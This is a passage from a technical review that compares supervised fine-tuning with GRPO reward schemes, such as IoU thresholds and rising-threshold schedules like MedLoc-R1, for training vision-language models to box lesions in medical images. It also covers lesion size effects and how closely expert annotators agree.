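Yang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, and supervised fine-tuning did better than GRPO with a raw-IoU reward on two of their three datasets. With supervised fine-tuning, 92.0% of heel boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5, compared with 74.2% for GRPO. For thyroid nodules, the figures were 62.4% and 57.2%. GRPO did slightly better on skin lesions, at 92.9% compared with 90.3%, but its results varied between runs by more than that difference. At a threshold of 0.8, supervised fine-tuning did better on all three datasets.

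Several differences could reconcile these results with MedGround-R1:

- **Training time.** Yang and colleagues evaluated their models at step 1,000. Supervised fine-tuning was also ahead at step 1,000 in MedGround-R1, and GRPO overtook it later.
- **Amount of data.** A model can memorize a few hundred examples, and its score on new images then falls. This is much less of a danger with RadVLM's million examples, which the model saw only twice.
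- **Starting model.** GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning shows it the correct box from the first step. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model got 35.8% of skin lesions right at the 0.5 threshold, but only 13.6% of heels and 9.7% of thyroid nodules. The raw-IoU reward kept up only on skin lesions.
- **Tuning.** Yang and colleagues gave GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model a weight of 0.4, compared with 0.04 in MedGround-R1 and 0.01 for RadVLM. A strong penalty could hold back a model that starts out poor, although Yang and colleagues say they tuned every baseline.

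These experiments don't show which factor matters most. Xu and colleagues varied only the training time, and Gundersen and colleagues ran the same GRPO procedure from two starting models, but neither group compared the two methods on different amounts of the same data. In their reply to peer reviewers, Xu and colleagues named the starting model as the main challenge and predicted that a medical model would do significantly better than the general one they had used.

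### MedReasoner

*MedReasoner* (Yan, Diao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) has the largest reported advantage for reinforcement learning. The team trained a medical model called Lingshu on questions that describe the target without naming it, such as which organ both detoxifies and stores nutrients. The dataset has about 14,000 images from ten types of imaging, including 2,500 for testing. Lingshu writes a box and two points, and a separate model that stays fixed during training turns these into an outline.

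| Training of Lingshu | Average IoU of the box |
|---|---|
| None | 8.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.15 |
| GRPO with threshold rewards | 15.85 |
| GRPO with graded rewards for the box and points | 32.42 |

The graded reward for the box is log(3 × IoU + 1) / log(4), before an adjustment for implausible boxes. It rises with every improvement in IoU, and fastest when the overlap is small. An IoU of 0.1 earns 0.19, and an IoU of 0.5 earns 0.66. The final score was twice as high with graded rewards as with threshold rewards, so the form of the reward can matter as much as whether a reward is used at all.

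The supervised result is suspiciously low. Training on more than 11,000 examples raised the average IoU by only one point, while supervised fine-tuning on in-domain boxes produced large gains in the other studies described here. Something about this run probably limited the improvement. One possible reason is that the reference answers contain long explanations, so the coordinates are only a small part of what the model learns to copy. I would not use the gap between 9 and 32 to estimate what reinforcement learning adds.

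Yan and colleagues also break the scores down by type of target. Training raised the average IoU from 6.3 to 33.6 on tumours, from 13.3 to 37.2 on other non-cancerous abnormalities, and from 12.0 to 30.5 on infections. For lungs it rose from 19.8 to 50.8, and for abdominal organs from 4.0 to 30.3. So the gains extend to abnormalities, and some organs are no easier to locate than tumours. But the breakdown leaves out the supervised version, so it doesn't show whether the reward had a particular advantage on abnormalities.

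### What the reward adds after strong supervised training

Like RadVLM, a model trained by Dukre and colleagues improved only slightly. They first fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters on about 150,000 examples. The tasks involve several images at once, such as finding what has changed between two scans or following a structure from slice to slice. The model reached an average IoU of 74.96 on 9,630 test questions. They then ran GRPO on 32,000 further examples, with a reward for IoU and format, and its average IoU rose to 75.32.

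The 95% interval for this gain runs from 0.05 to 0.69 points and accounts only for variation from the choice of test questions. To see how much the result varied between training runs, Dukre and colleagues repeated a short GRPO run three times and tested the models on a separate set, where the average gain was 0.06 points.

The average change was small, but individual tasks changed more. Tracking an object across images improved by 3.1 points. Finding the same kind of lesion or structure in very different images got worse by 4.6 points, though a larger model with 9 billion parameters did not show this drop. The benchmark mixes organs and lesions, so these figures do not show the effect on abnormalities alone.

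The model had room to improve. On 128 training prompts from the four hardest tasks, 67.7% of its sampled boxes reached an IoU of 0.5, but 84.4% of the prompts had at least one such box among eight samples. GRPO should in principle make these better boxes more common, but here it mostly did not.

Dukre and colleagues also describe a mistake that shows how easily such small effects can be missed. GRPO at first seemed to make the model 3 to 5 points worse, because the software had saved the trained model with a lower limit on image resolution. This error was about ten times as large as the gain they were trying to measure.

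A study outside medicine suggests that the reward can still improve localization more than further supervised training does. *VIEScore2* (2026) describes a model that evaluates images and marks defects on a grid. After supervised fine-tuning, GRPO with an overlap reward raised its IoU by 2.4 to 2.9 points out of 100 in three runs, while another pass of supervised fine-tuning raised it by 0.1. The RadVLM experiment lacks this control. However, the model in *VIEScore2* started with an IoU of only about 30, so it had far more room to improve than the model of Dukre and colleagues.

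### Does it help to reason in writing first?

Many of these systems write out their reasoning before they give a box, but this did not help RadVLM. Gundersen and colleagues trained a version of it to reason, using about 28,000 examples with explanations that a larger model had written after seeing the correct answer. After GRPO, this version scored 43.9 on abnormalities, compared with 45.9 for the version that answered directly. It also scored lower on both phrase datasets, but 0.4 points higher on anatomy. The gap on abnormalities was wider for the general model, which scored 27.6 after GRPO with reasoning and 36.0 without it.

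Gundersen and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The extra fine-tuning may have damaged the model, or the written reasoning may contain little that helps place a box.

MedReasoner seems to benefit from reasoning before it answers. It scored 32.4 when Yan and colleagues asked it to reason first and 30.3 when they asked for the box directly. But its training had always included reasoning, so the direct prompt was unfamiliar. The same reasoning prompt slightly lowered the untrained Lingshu's score, from 9.4 to 8.2. The questions also call for reasoning, since a model has to work out, for example, which organ stores nutrients before it can look for it.

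Dukre and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with and without written explanations. The explanations raised the average IoU by 3.6 points. They raised it by about 15 points on finding differences between images, but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on three other tasks, including finding a described region. The gain on differences is uncertain because the version without explanations may just have been poorly trained for those tasks. MedSeq-Grounder, an earlier model trained without explanations, scored slightly higher on them than the 4-billion-parameter model trained with explanations.

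Reasoning may therefore help when the model has to identify the target or compare several images. There is little evidence so far that it helps a model draw a box around a named finding in a single X-ray.

### How well do current general-purpose models do without this training?

Open general-purpose models are still poor at locating abnormalities. In October 2026, Fecso, Morano and colleagues tested 27 of them on cross-sectional scans of the retina in *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models*. Ophthalmologists had drawn 4,537 boxes around 13 kinds of abnormality in 815 scans. The best model had an F1 of 23.7 out of 100 and found only 16.5% of the abnormalities on average across the 13 kinds. The scoring was fairly lenient, since several partial boxes could together count as finding one lesion.

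Supervised fine-tuning closed much of the gap to human agreement. Fecso and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on boxes from other retinal scans, without any reinforcement learning, and its F1 rose from 13.3 to 31.4. Adding questions and answers about the retina raised it to 33.9. A second human reading of 84 of the scans agreed with the first at an F1 of 41.0. The fine-tuned model scored 31.2 on those scans, about 10 points lower.

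The average again combines results for very different targets. The fine-tuned model scored 95.1 on macular holes, which have a distinctive shape, and 3.0 on areas where the pigmented layer beneath the retina has been lost.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for chest X-rays in *RadSight*. Their model, also trained without reinforcement learning, reached an average IoU of 35.2 on regions of disease. Qwen3-VL scored 17.1 on the same test, and five other general and medical models scored between 5.5 and 22.4. RadSight scored 64.3 on CT scans, but that test includes organs as well as lesions, so the two scores aren't a fair comparison between X-rays and CT.

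These results do not cover the leading closed models. Fecso and colleagues left them out because most do not naturally produce box coordinates and hospitals can't run them locally. Yan and colleagues did test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had average IoUs of 2.7 and 7.9, but both models are now far out of date.

### Dividing the credit between reward and data

The RadVLM results show roughly how much supervised fine-tuning and the overlap reward each contribute to locating abnormalities on chest X-rays. The score rises by 40.8 points, from 5.1 for the untrained general model to 45.9 for RadVLM after GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 39.1 of these points and the reward for the last 1.7. But when the general model is trained with GRPO without supervised fine-tuning first, the reward raises the score by 30.9 points.

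The two answers differ so much because both methods learn from in-domain boxes. An overlap reward can't be calculated without a reference box, so none of these experiments separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. They compare two ways of using the boxes, and a model trained to copy reference answers can learn most of what it could learn from the reward.

The medical results suggest that the reward adds between 0 and 4 points when boxes are plentiful and supervised training is good. It may add more when there are only a few hundred boxes, but the main evidence is MedGround-R1, where much of the advantage depended on a second reward. A better test would train one model on increasingly large subsets of the same boxes, tune both supervised training and reinforcement learning at each size, and report lesions separately from organs.

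## Why can the reward give no signal on hard cases, and does a rising threshold help?

GRPO provides no learning signal when all the answers in a group get the same reward. With a threshold reward, this happens whenever no box in the group reaches the threshold. The table shows the earlier group of four boxes at two thresholds.

| IoU | Reward at 0.5 | Advantage at 0.5 | Reward at 0.3 | Advantage at 0.3 |
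|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model gets no credit for the box that nearly passes and no correction for the worst one. With a threshold of 0.3, two boxes pass, and training moves the model towards them.

Yang and colleagues call this problem reward sparsity. To overcome it, they built MedLoc-R1 (CVPR 2026), which starts with a low threshold and raises it as the model improves.

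### The hardest lesions teach least

The less likely each box is to pass, the more often a group contains no hit. Suppose the model draws eight boxes per image. If each box has a 50% chance of passing, 0.4% of groups contain no hit. This rises to 43% of groups with a 10% chance and 92% with a 1% chance. The lesions on which the model is worst therefore contribute least to its training. In a group without a hit, only the penalty for drifting from the starting model still affects training, and it pulls the model back towards its original behaviour.

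This was an obstacle for the 3-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues trained. Before training, only 9.7% of its boxes for thyroid nodules reached an IoU of 0.5. If its sampled boxes were about as good as its test answers, at least 44% of the thyroid groups had no hit at the start. The true share was probably higher, because failures concentrate on particular images.

Dukre and colleagues' test of 128 difficult prompts shows how concentrated the failures were. About two thirds of the sampled boxes reached an IoU of 0.5, but on 20 prompts all eight boxes failed. A group of eight failures would almost never have occurred if the prompts had been equally hard. Of those 20 prompts, 12 were among the 32 that asked the model to match a region across different views.

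GRPO partly compensates for rare success. A single hit among eight boxes gets an advantage of 2.65, while each hit gets 1 when half the boxes hit. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation generally gives extra weight to improvements on the easiest and hardest questions. But this weighting can't help a group with no hits.

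Very easy images also give no signal, because when every box in a group passes, the rewards are equal. A low threshold therefore lets the model learn from hard images but does little to tighten boxes that already pass. *OPERA* (2026), a paper on outlining objects in video, reports much lower scores when the threshold was too high or too low. With a threshold of 0.5, the system scored 53.3 on a combined measure of region and outline accuracy. With 0.7, it scored 21.0, and the average reward stayed near 0.20 for the first 1,500 steps. With 0.3, the reward climbed to about 0.75 because oversized boxes could pass, but the system scored only 26.7.

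### How MedLoc-R1 raises the threshold

MedLoc-R1 keeps the 0-or-1 reward and ordinary GRPO. It adds a rule for deciding when the threshold should rise:

1. Training starts with a threshold of 0.3. The model draws eight boxes per image, and each box that reaches the threshold earns 1.
2. A program keeps a sliding window of the last 30 training steps and computes three numbers from it. The hit rate is the share of boxes that reached the threshold. The stability measure is the standard deviation of the hit rate from step to step. The margin is the average IoU minus the threshold.
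3. The threshold rises only if all three numbers are good enough. Below a threshold of 0.6, the hit rate must be at least 80%, its standard deviation at most 0.20 and the margin at least 0.10. From 0.6 upwards, the first two requirements relax to 75% and 0.35, and the margin stays at 0.10.
4. The threshold goes up by 0.15 at first and by 0.10 later, so it passes through 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70 on its way to 0.80, where it stops.
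5. After each rise, the program discards the older half of the window and refills it with new results.

The margin keeps the threshold from rising when most boxes only just pass, and the stability condition keeps it from rising after a short run of easy images. Yang and colleagues also specify a final step of 0.05 for thresholds of 0.75 and above, but with the default settings the threshold jumps from 0.70 to 0.80 and that step is never used.

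These conditions are strict, so the threshold may not have reached 0.8 on every dataset. On thyroid nodules, the threshold rises above 0.60 only once 75% of recent boxes have an IoU of at least 0.60, but only 66% of the finished model's test boxes reached even 0.5. On heels, the last rise requires an average IoU of 0.80 over the window, but the published accuracies imply that the finished model averaged at most 0.795 on the test images. The model may have done better on its training images, but the thyroid gap in particular is large.

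### Results on skin, heel and thyroid

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. HAM10000 contains close-up photographs of skin lesions, with 8,012 for training and 2,003 for testing. HEEL contains X-rays of the foot, with 3,164 for training and 792 for testing. The target in HEEL is the heel bone, whether or not the foot is diseased. They used 2,655 thyroid ultrasound images from TN3K for training and 544 for testing.

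The table gives the percentage of the 3-billion-parameter model's boxes that reached an IoU of 0.5 and 0.8. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Training | Skin, 0.5 | Skin, 0.8 | Heel, 0.5 | Heel, 0.8 | Thyroid, 0.5 | Thyroid, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 3.4 | 13.6 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.3 ± 1.2 | 74.2 ± 2.2 | 92.0 ± 1.4 | 45.2 ± 3.4 | 62.4 ± 2.8 | 28.7 ± 2.8 |
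| GRPO, fixed threshold of 0.5 | 64.7 ± 2.9 | 18.6 ± 2.0 | 66.8 ± 3.2 | 4.2 ± 0.7 | 43.0 ± 2.9 | 10.9 ± 1.5 |
| GRPO, schedule fixed in advance (V-Triune) | 88.9 ± 1.7 | 64.4 ± 2.8 | 67.6 ± 3.5 | 25.1 ± 2.7 | 43.5 ± 2.7 | 15.6 ± 1.9 |
| GRPO, raw IoU | 92.9 ± 3.2 | 69.3 ± 3.2 | 74.2 ± 3.7 | 11.5 ± 3.2 | 57.2 ± 2.3 | 21.9 ± 2.6 |
| MedLoc-R1 | 94.5 ± 0.9 | 76.0 ± 1.4 | 94.2 ± 1.9 | 47.4 ± 2.7 | 66.2 ± 1.9 | 29.6 ± 2.2 |

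The rising threshold beats the fixed one by 27 points on heels at 0.5 and by 43 points at 0.8, but it beats supervised fine-tuning by only 0.9 to 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues report significance tests against the other GRPO rewards but not against supervised fine-tuning. Only the 4.2-point gain on skin lesions at 0.5 is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On these datasets, the rising threshold therefore mostly brings GRPO up to the level of supervised fine-tuning, and perhaps slightly above it.

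The gain over raw IoU at the 0.5 threshold is largest on heels, at 20 points, compared with 9 on thyroid nodules and 1.6 on skin lesions. Yang and colleagues motivate the method with small and ambiguous lesions, so thyroid nodules are a better test of it than the heel, a normal bone that appears in every image. MedLoc-R1 versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters located heels more precisely, reaching about 58% at the 0.8 threshold, but scored 27.0% and 27.5% on thyroid nodules, no better than the small model.

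Yang and colleagues call the fixed-threshold baseline VLM-R1, which is misleading. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reward the IoU itself when the task is to find one box, so their method is closer to the raw-IoU row. Yang and colleagues also report a weight of 0.4 on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This may be a misprint, because *VLM-R1* uses 0.04 and the other settings are nearly the same in both papers.

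Three further baselines at the 0.5 threshold help to interpret the main results:

| Method | Skin | Heel | Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, a conventional detector that takes text prompts | 84.3 | 83.6 | 32.7 |
| BoxMed-RL's reward | 92.4 | 74.5 | 56.4 |
| MedGround-R1 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 51.4 |

Yang and colleagues treated BoxMed-RL's reward as equivalent to raw IoU, and its scores are within a point of those for raw IoU, which makes it less likely that the raw-IoU result was due to chance. MedGround-R1 also uses a fixed overlap threshold of 0.5, but it scored 89.5 on heels, compared with 66.8 for the plain fixed threshold. It adds a score from an image-text model, which can differ between boxes even when all of them fail the threshold. A second reward may therefore remove much of the sparsity without raising the threshold during training, though other differences between the systems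 could also have contributed.

### How much depends on the details of the schedule?

Yang and colleagues removed parts of MedLoc-R1 and retrained it on skin lesions. The full version scored 94.96 in this experiment but 94.46 in the main results.

| Change | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 94.96 |
| No hit-rate condition | 82.33 |
| No stability condition | 89.72 |
| No margin condition | 90.86 |
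| Hit-rate condition only | 88.32 |
| Margin condition only | 84.92 |
| Stability condition only | 86.87 |
| Constant settings, cautious | 87.92 |
| Constant settings, moderate | 83.92 |
| Constant settings, aggressive | 71.54 |

The hit-rate condition matters most, which is plausible because without it the threshold can rise before enough boxes pass. Every weakened version in the table scored below the 92.9 that raw IoU achieved on the same dataset with no schedule to tune, which is a reason for caution in adopting the method.

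The effect of the step sizes is less clear. A test with a constant step of 0.25 scored 77.1, while one that switched from a step of 0.25 to 0.20 at a threshold of 0.60 scored 93.1. If both started at 0.3, they used the same thresholds, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80, because the second schedule reached its target before the smaller step could apply. In that case, something other than the step size must explain the 16-point difference, and the paper doesn't identify it. It could be another setting or variation between runs, since no spread over seeds is reported for these tests.

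Two simpler versions start the threshold at 0.2 and raise it toward 0.8 in steps that shrink according to a linear or cosine formula. Both scored within about 4 points of the main version at the 0.5 threshold on all three datasets. At 0.8 on skin lesions, the linear version scored 55.7 and the cosine version 72.8, compared with 76.0 for the main version.

Group size also matters, as expected from the argument about empty groups. MedLoc-R1 scored 89.1 on skin lesions with four boxes per group, 93.5 with six and 94.5 with eight. Using ten brought no further gain.

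### Does raw IoU give too little contrast?

Raw IoU should not be sparse in the same way, since any difference in overlap changes the reward. Yang and colleagues attribute its weaker results to early boxes differing only slightly in IoU, which gives GRPO too little contrast to learn from.

This explanation conflicts with GRPO's formula, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Boxes with IoUs of 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.045 get nearly the same advantages as boxes with IoUs ten times as high. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, proves more generally that adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The small constant in the denominator makes the result for multiplication only approximate. Yang and colleagues put this constant under the square root without giving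 its value, but even 0.0001 would shrink the low-overlap group's advantages by only about a fifth.

The same paper shows how far the amplification can go. If seven of eight boxes have an IoU of 0.200 and the eighth has 0.201, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same values as for one hit among seven misses. Raw IoU can therefore give too much contrast. It gives too little mainly when the boxes are identical or all miss the lesion completely, and a threshold reward gives no signal in those cases either.

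Several other explanations are possible.

GRPO can amplify noise by giving substantial weight to a difference of 0.001 in IoU, even though two annotators would likely disagree by much more. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division by the standard deviation improved text models when their rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) argues mathematically that questions with little variation in reward get disproportionately noisy updates. A threshold hides small differences unless the scores fall on opposite sides of it. In *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* (2026), a 0-or-1 reward also beat two continuous ones, which the paper attributes to numerical noise in the continuous scores. But that reward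 measured whether a description singled out its target, so the result may not carry over to IoU, which a program computes exactly.

When a format reward is added to the IoU, an unreadable answer narrows the gaps between the readable answers' advantages, as described earlier. This effect is extreme when overlaps are small. For example, if three readable boxes have IoUs of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.045, a fourth answer is unreadable, and the format reward is 0 or 1, the readable boxes get advantages of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.62. The model therefore learns almost nothing about which box is best. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) avoids this problem by normalizing the grounding reward separately from the others. Yang and colleagues describe no format reward in MedLoc-R1, so this explanation applies to their raw-IoU runs only if the code for those runs contained one.

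A threshold changes which images affect training. With raw IoU, every group with any variation in reward carries the same total weight, however small or unimportant the differences, but with a threshold only groups that contain both hits and misses count. A rising threshold therefore keeps training focused on images the model sometimes gets right at the current level of precision. This could be the main benefit of MedLoc-R1, but no experiment in the paper isolates it.

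**Training time.** Raw IoU might simply learn more slowly on heels and thyroid nodules and catch up after step 1,000, when the comparison ended.

Training with raw IoU but without dividing by the standard deviation would be a useful test. Results should improve if the problem is amplified noise and get worse if it is too little contrast, because small differences in IoU would then produce small updates.

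Results elsewhere do not suggest that raw or graded overlap rewards are generally too weak. Yan and colleagues doubled MedReasoner's final IoU by replacing threshold rewards with graded ones. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) reports that training on everyday photographs was unstable with a reward of six terms and 15 adjustable settings, but became stable when the reward was just the IoU plus a tenth of a format score.

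### Schedules fixed in advance and smooth thresholds

The V-Triune row in the main results is a re-implementation of an earlier method for everyday images, from *One RL to See Them All* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025). The method raises the IoU threshold as training progresses, from 0.85 for the first 10% of training to 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 after that. The reward is the box's IoU if it passes the threshold and zero otherwise.

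Ma and colleagues tested the schedule on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, using images with several objects. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model learned quickly and then got worse, while with 0.99 it learned slowly. The rising schedule did better than either. With a looser schedule that ended at 0.85, the model stopped improving too early, and a schedule that started at 0.90 slowed early learning. They attribute the decline at 0.5 to many coarse boxes earning similar rewards. This explanation is open to the same objection as the one about raw IoU, because GRPO enlarges small differences in reward whenever all the boxes in a group pass.

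These thresholds make sense only for a model that already draws good boxes. On thyroid nodules, 1.3% of the boxes from Yang and colleagues' untrained model reached an IoU of 0.8, so with a starting threshold of 0.85, at least 90% of groups would have no box that met it. Yang and colleagues say they tuned every baseline, but they do not give the thresholds for their version. We therefore can't tell whether it did poorly on heels and nodules because of the fixed timing or the choice of thresholds.

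Ma and colleagues also tried adjusting the threshold to the model's performance but found no clear advantage over the fixed schedule. Their controller raised the threshold when the success rate in the current batch exceeded a target and lowered it when the rate fell below the target. With a target of 90%, the threshold stalled at about 0.85, while with targets of 70% or less, it reached 0.99 too soon and training became unstable. MedLoc-R1 uses a longer record and two additional conditions, and it never lowers the threshold, which may be why it works better. The starting models also differed in how well they knew the task, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

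V-Triune partly addresses this problem by filtering its training data. Before training, Ma and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each localization question and kept only questions whose answers earned a total IoU reward between 2 and 10, which removed those that were nearly hopeless or already easy. This makes empty groups rarer, but in a medical dataset the same filter would discard the lesions that the model most often misses.

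A smooth threshold avoids both the schedule and the filter. In 2026, Dukre and colleagues tried one that adds a bonus of up to 0.2 to the raw IoU, rising steeply around an IoU of 0.5. An improvement from 0.45 to 0.55 then raises the reward by about 0.19 instead of 0.10, while an improvement from 0.10 to 0.20 still raises it by 0.10. The average IoU rose by 0.36 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.89. After a small change to the prompt's formatting, a later checkpoint showed no gain over the starting model. The model had already gone through extensive supervised fine-tuning, so these results are limited evidence about whether a smooth threshold would help a weak model.

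### What a rising threshold leaves unchanged

A threshold schedule changes how much overlap a box needs to earn a reward, but not how the program measures overlap. A box that misses the lesion has an IoU of 0 and fails at every threshold, however close it is to the lesion. If the best box in a group has an IoU of 0.2, every box fails even the opening threshold of 0.3, so the group gives no signal.

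Yang and colleagues show six failures of the finished model and attribute them mainly to imprecise box placement rather than to choosing the wrong target. The printed coordinates only partly support this. Four of the boxes have IoUs between 0.24 and 0.40, but the one for a thyroid nodule has an IoU of 0.03, and the one for a skin lesion ends 125 pixels to the left of the lesion.

The schedule also depends on accurate reference boxes, and errors in them matter more as the threshold rises. In the earlier heel example, the second reader's box had an IoU of 0.79 with the published reference. A model that copied this reader exactly would receive the full reward at a threshold of 0.70 but none at 0.80.

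## How does the size of a lesion change what the reward pays for?

IoU measures an error relative to the size of the target. Suppose a lesion fills a square s pixels wide, and the model draws a box of exactly the right size but d pixels too far to one side. The two boxes share s − d pixels of width and together cover s + d, so:

IoU = (s − d) / (s + d)

A 5-pixel error gives 0.60 on a 20-pixel nodule and 0.95 on a 200-pixel opacity. The table adds other errors of 5 pixels.

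| Width of lesion | 5 pixels to the side | 5 to the side and 5 down | 5 too wide on every side | 5 too narrow on every side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A threshold of 0.5 allows a sideways error of a third of the box's width, which is under 7 pixels for the nodule and 67 for the opacity. A threshold of 0.8 allows a ninth of the width, or about 2 and 22 pixels. In *EFLNet* (2023), a paper on finding small targets in infrared images, a shift that lowered IoU from 0.47 to 0.08 for a tiny target lowered it only from 0.80 to 0.51 for one of normal size.

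GRPO removes part of this difference because it compares boxes only with others for the same image. A bigger problem arises when the boxes don't overlap the lesion at all. If a model's boxes are all about 30 pixels off, every box misses the 20-pixel nodule and earns zero. On the 200-pixel opacity, boxes with the same error still have an IoU of about 0.74, and small improvements raise the reward.

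Errors of this size are realistic. Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *MedVision*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to locate and measure structures, mostly in CT and MRI scans. To measure a lesion, the model first estimates where its long and short axes end. These points were off by 6.0% of the image diagonal on average, or about 43 pixels on a 512-pixel-square image. A box shifted sideways by that much would miss a 40-pixel lesion completely but keep an IoU of 0.65 on a 200-pixel one. (Large lesions may account for much of the average error, so small ones may do better than this suggests.)

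The same model had an average IoU of 72.0 out of 100 on anatomy and 38.2 on lesions. Part of that gap is probably due to size. The model scored 20.2 on the adrenal glands, which are small, lower than on any of the eight lesion groups, and 94.3 on the bones of the knee. Yao and colleagues also report that small targets were harder in general. But small structures are often also faint, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difficulty comes from the IoU formula.

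### Too wide costs less than too narrow

The last two columns of the table differ because IoU treats excess and missing area differently. For a box with the same centre as the lesion and a margin of m pixels on every side:

IoU if too wide = s² / (s + 2m)²

IoU if too narrow = (s − 2m)² / s²

A box that is too large always scores higher than one that is too small by the same margin. For a lesion 100 pixels across, a box that extends 10 pixels too far on every side scores 0.69, while one that falls 10 pixels short on every side scores 0.64. The gap nearly disappears for large lesions and grows for small ones, so a model that will inevitably be off by a few pixels loses less reward by drawing boxes around small lesions too large. The bias is mild, and many radiologists would also rather include a margin than cut off an edge.

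### A box that covers two guesses

Uncertainty about position increases the model's incentive to draw large boxes, but only under some rewards. Suppose a lesion of width s is equally likely to be at either of two positions d pixels apart, where d is no more than s. The model can box one position or draw a box of width s + d that covers both.

Suppose a lesion of width s is equally likely to be at either of two places a distance d apart, where d < s. If the model chooses one place, its IoU is 1 when it is right and (s − d) / (s + d) when it is wrong, which averages to s / (s + d). If it covers both places, its IoU is always s / (s + d). The two strategies earn the same average IoU but not the same average reward under a threshold, for example when a lesion 30 pixels wide is at one of two places 24 pixels apart.

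| Box | IoU if the lesion is at the first place | IoU if it is at the second | Average IoU | Average reward with threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | 1 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Both places | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 |

When the distance d between the two possible places is less than a third of the lesion's width s, a normal-sized box at either place earns the full threshold reward. When d is between s/3 and s, choosing one place earns half the reward on average, while a wide box covering both places is certain to earn all of it. A normal-sized box halfway between the two places is also certain to earn the full reward if d is at most 2s/3, so the model needs an oversized box to be sure of the reward only when d is between 2s/3 and s. When d is greater than s, the wide box also fails.

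The two rewards differ even more when the model gives one place a higher probability. If it gives the first place in the example a 90% probability, choosing that place earns an average IoU of 0.91, compared with 0.56 for covering both. With the threshold, choosing the first place earns an average of 0.9, and covering both still earns 1. So raw IoU favours choosing the likelier place, however small the difference in probability, but a threshold can favour covering both even when one place is almost certain.

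Hedging is worst for small and medium-sized lesions. If a lesion could be in either of two places 24 pixels apart and the overlap threshold is 0.5, a box covering both places has the advantage over a guess at one when the lesion is 24 to 72 pixels wide. On a 200-pixel opacity, either guess would pass, so the model has no reason to hedge. Raising the threshold to 0.8 limits hedging, because the wide box then passes only if the distance between the places is at most a quarter of the lesion's width. But a schedule that rises from 0.3 initially rewards hedging across distances up to 2.3 times the lesion's width, which later stages have to undo.

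Yang and colleagues describe the boxes from their fixed-threshold model as often either oversized or shifted, but neither of their two examples looks like a successful hedge. The oversized heel box from the first section had an IoU of only 0.23, so it would have received no reward at a threshold of 0.5. The other box, for a thyroid nodule, has only 57% of the reference area and lies too far to the left.

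The oversized boxes may predate the training. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL covered 77.4% of the lesion on average, but the lesion made up only 3.8% of its box, which implies boxes roughly twenty times the lesion's area. Yang and colleagues started from a smaller model of the same family, and a fixed threshold that rarely gave any signal would have done little to shrink its boxes. Tracking the ratio of box area to reference area during training, both with a threshold and with raw IoU, would help separate the two explanations.

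### How closely do experts agree on the edges?

Radiologists often disagree about the edges of a finding by more than an IoU threshold of 0.5 allows. In *CheXTemporal* (Prakash, Gao and colleagues, 2026), radiologists marked findings on pairs of chest X-rays taken at different times, and a second radiologist annotated some of the cases again without seeing the first boxes. Across 497 cases, the average IoU between matched boxes was 0.43 on both the earlier and the later images. About 70% of matched boxes reached an IoU of 0.3, but only 39% reached 0.5. A model trained with a threshold of 0.5 would have received no reward for about six in ten of the second radiologist's matched boxes.

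Two readers' boxes have an IoU of about 0.43 if they share a centre and one is about one and a half times as wide and as high as the other. Agreement between readers depended strongly on the finding, with an IoU of about 0.70 for an enlarged heart, which has a clear outline, and about 0.31 for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) on the earlier images and for pneumothorax (air around the lung) on the later ones.

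Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions, which asked for approximate boxes. Discussion among readers might reduce it. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (2021), radiologists marked findings with ellipses, and between the first two phases the team discussed examples with low overlap. IoU was computed only when at least two radiologists had marked the same finding as possible or more likely, so it doesn't measure disagreement about whether the finding is present.

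*CheXthought* (2026) reports higher agreement on chest X-rays, with an average IoU of 0.60 over 56,248 pairs of annotations. About 50,000 of these pairs concern support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, which have sharper edges than most disease. The annotations also record visual attention and include regions for images with no finding, where agreement was 0.62. The figure of 0.43 is more relevant for judging boxes around abnormalities.

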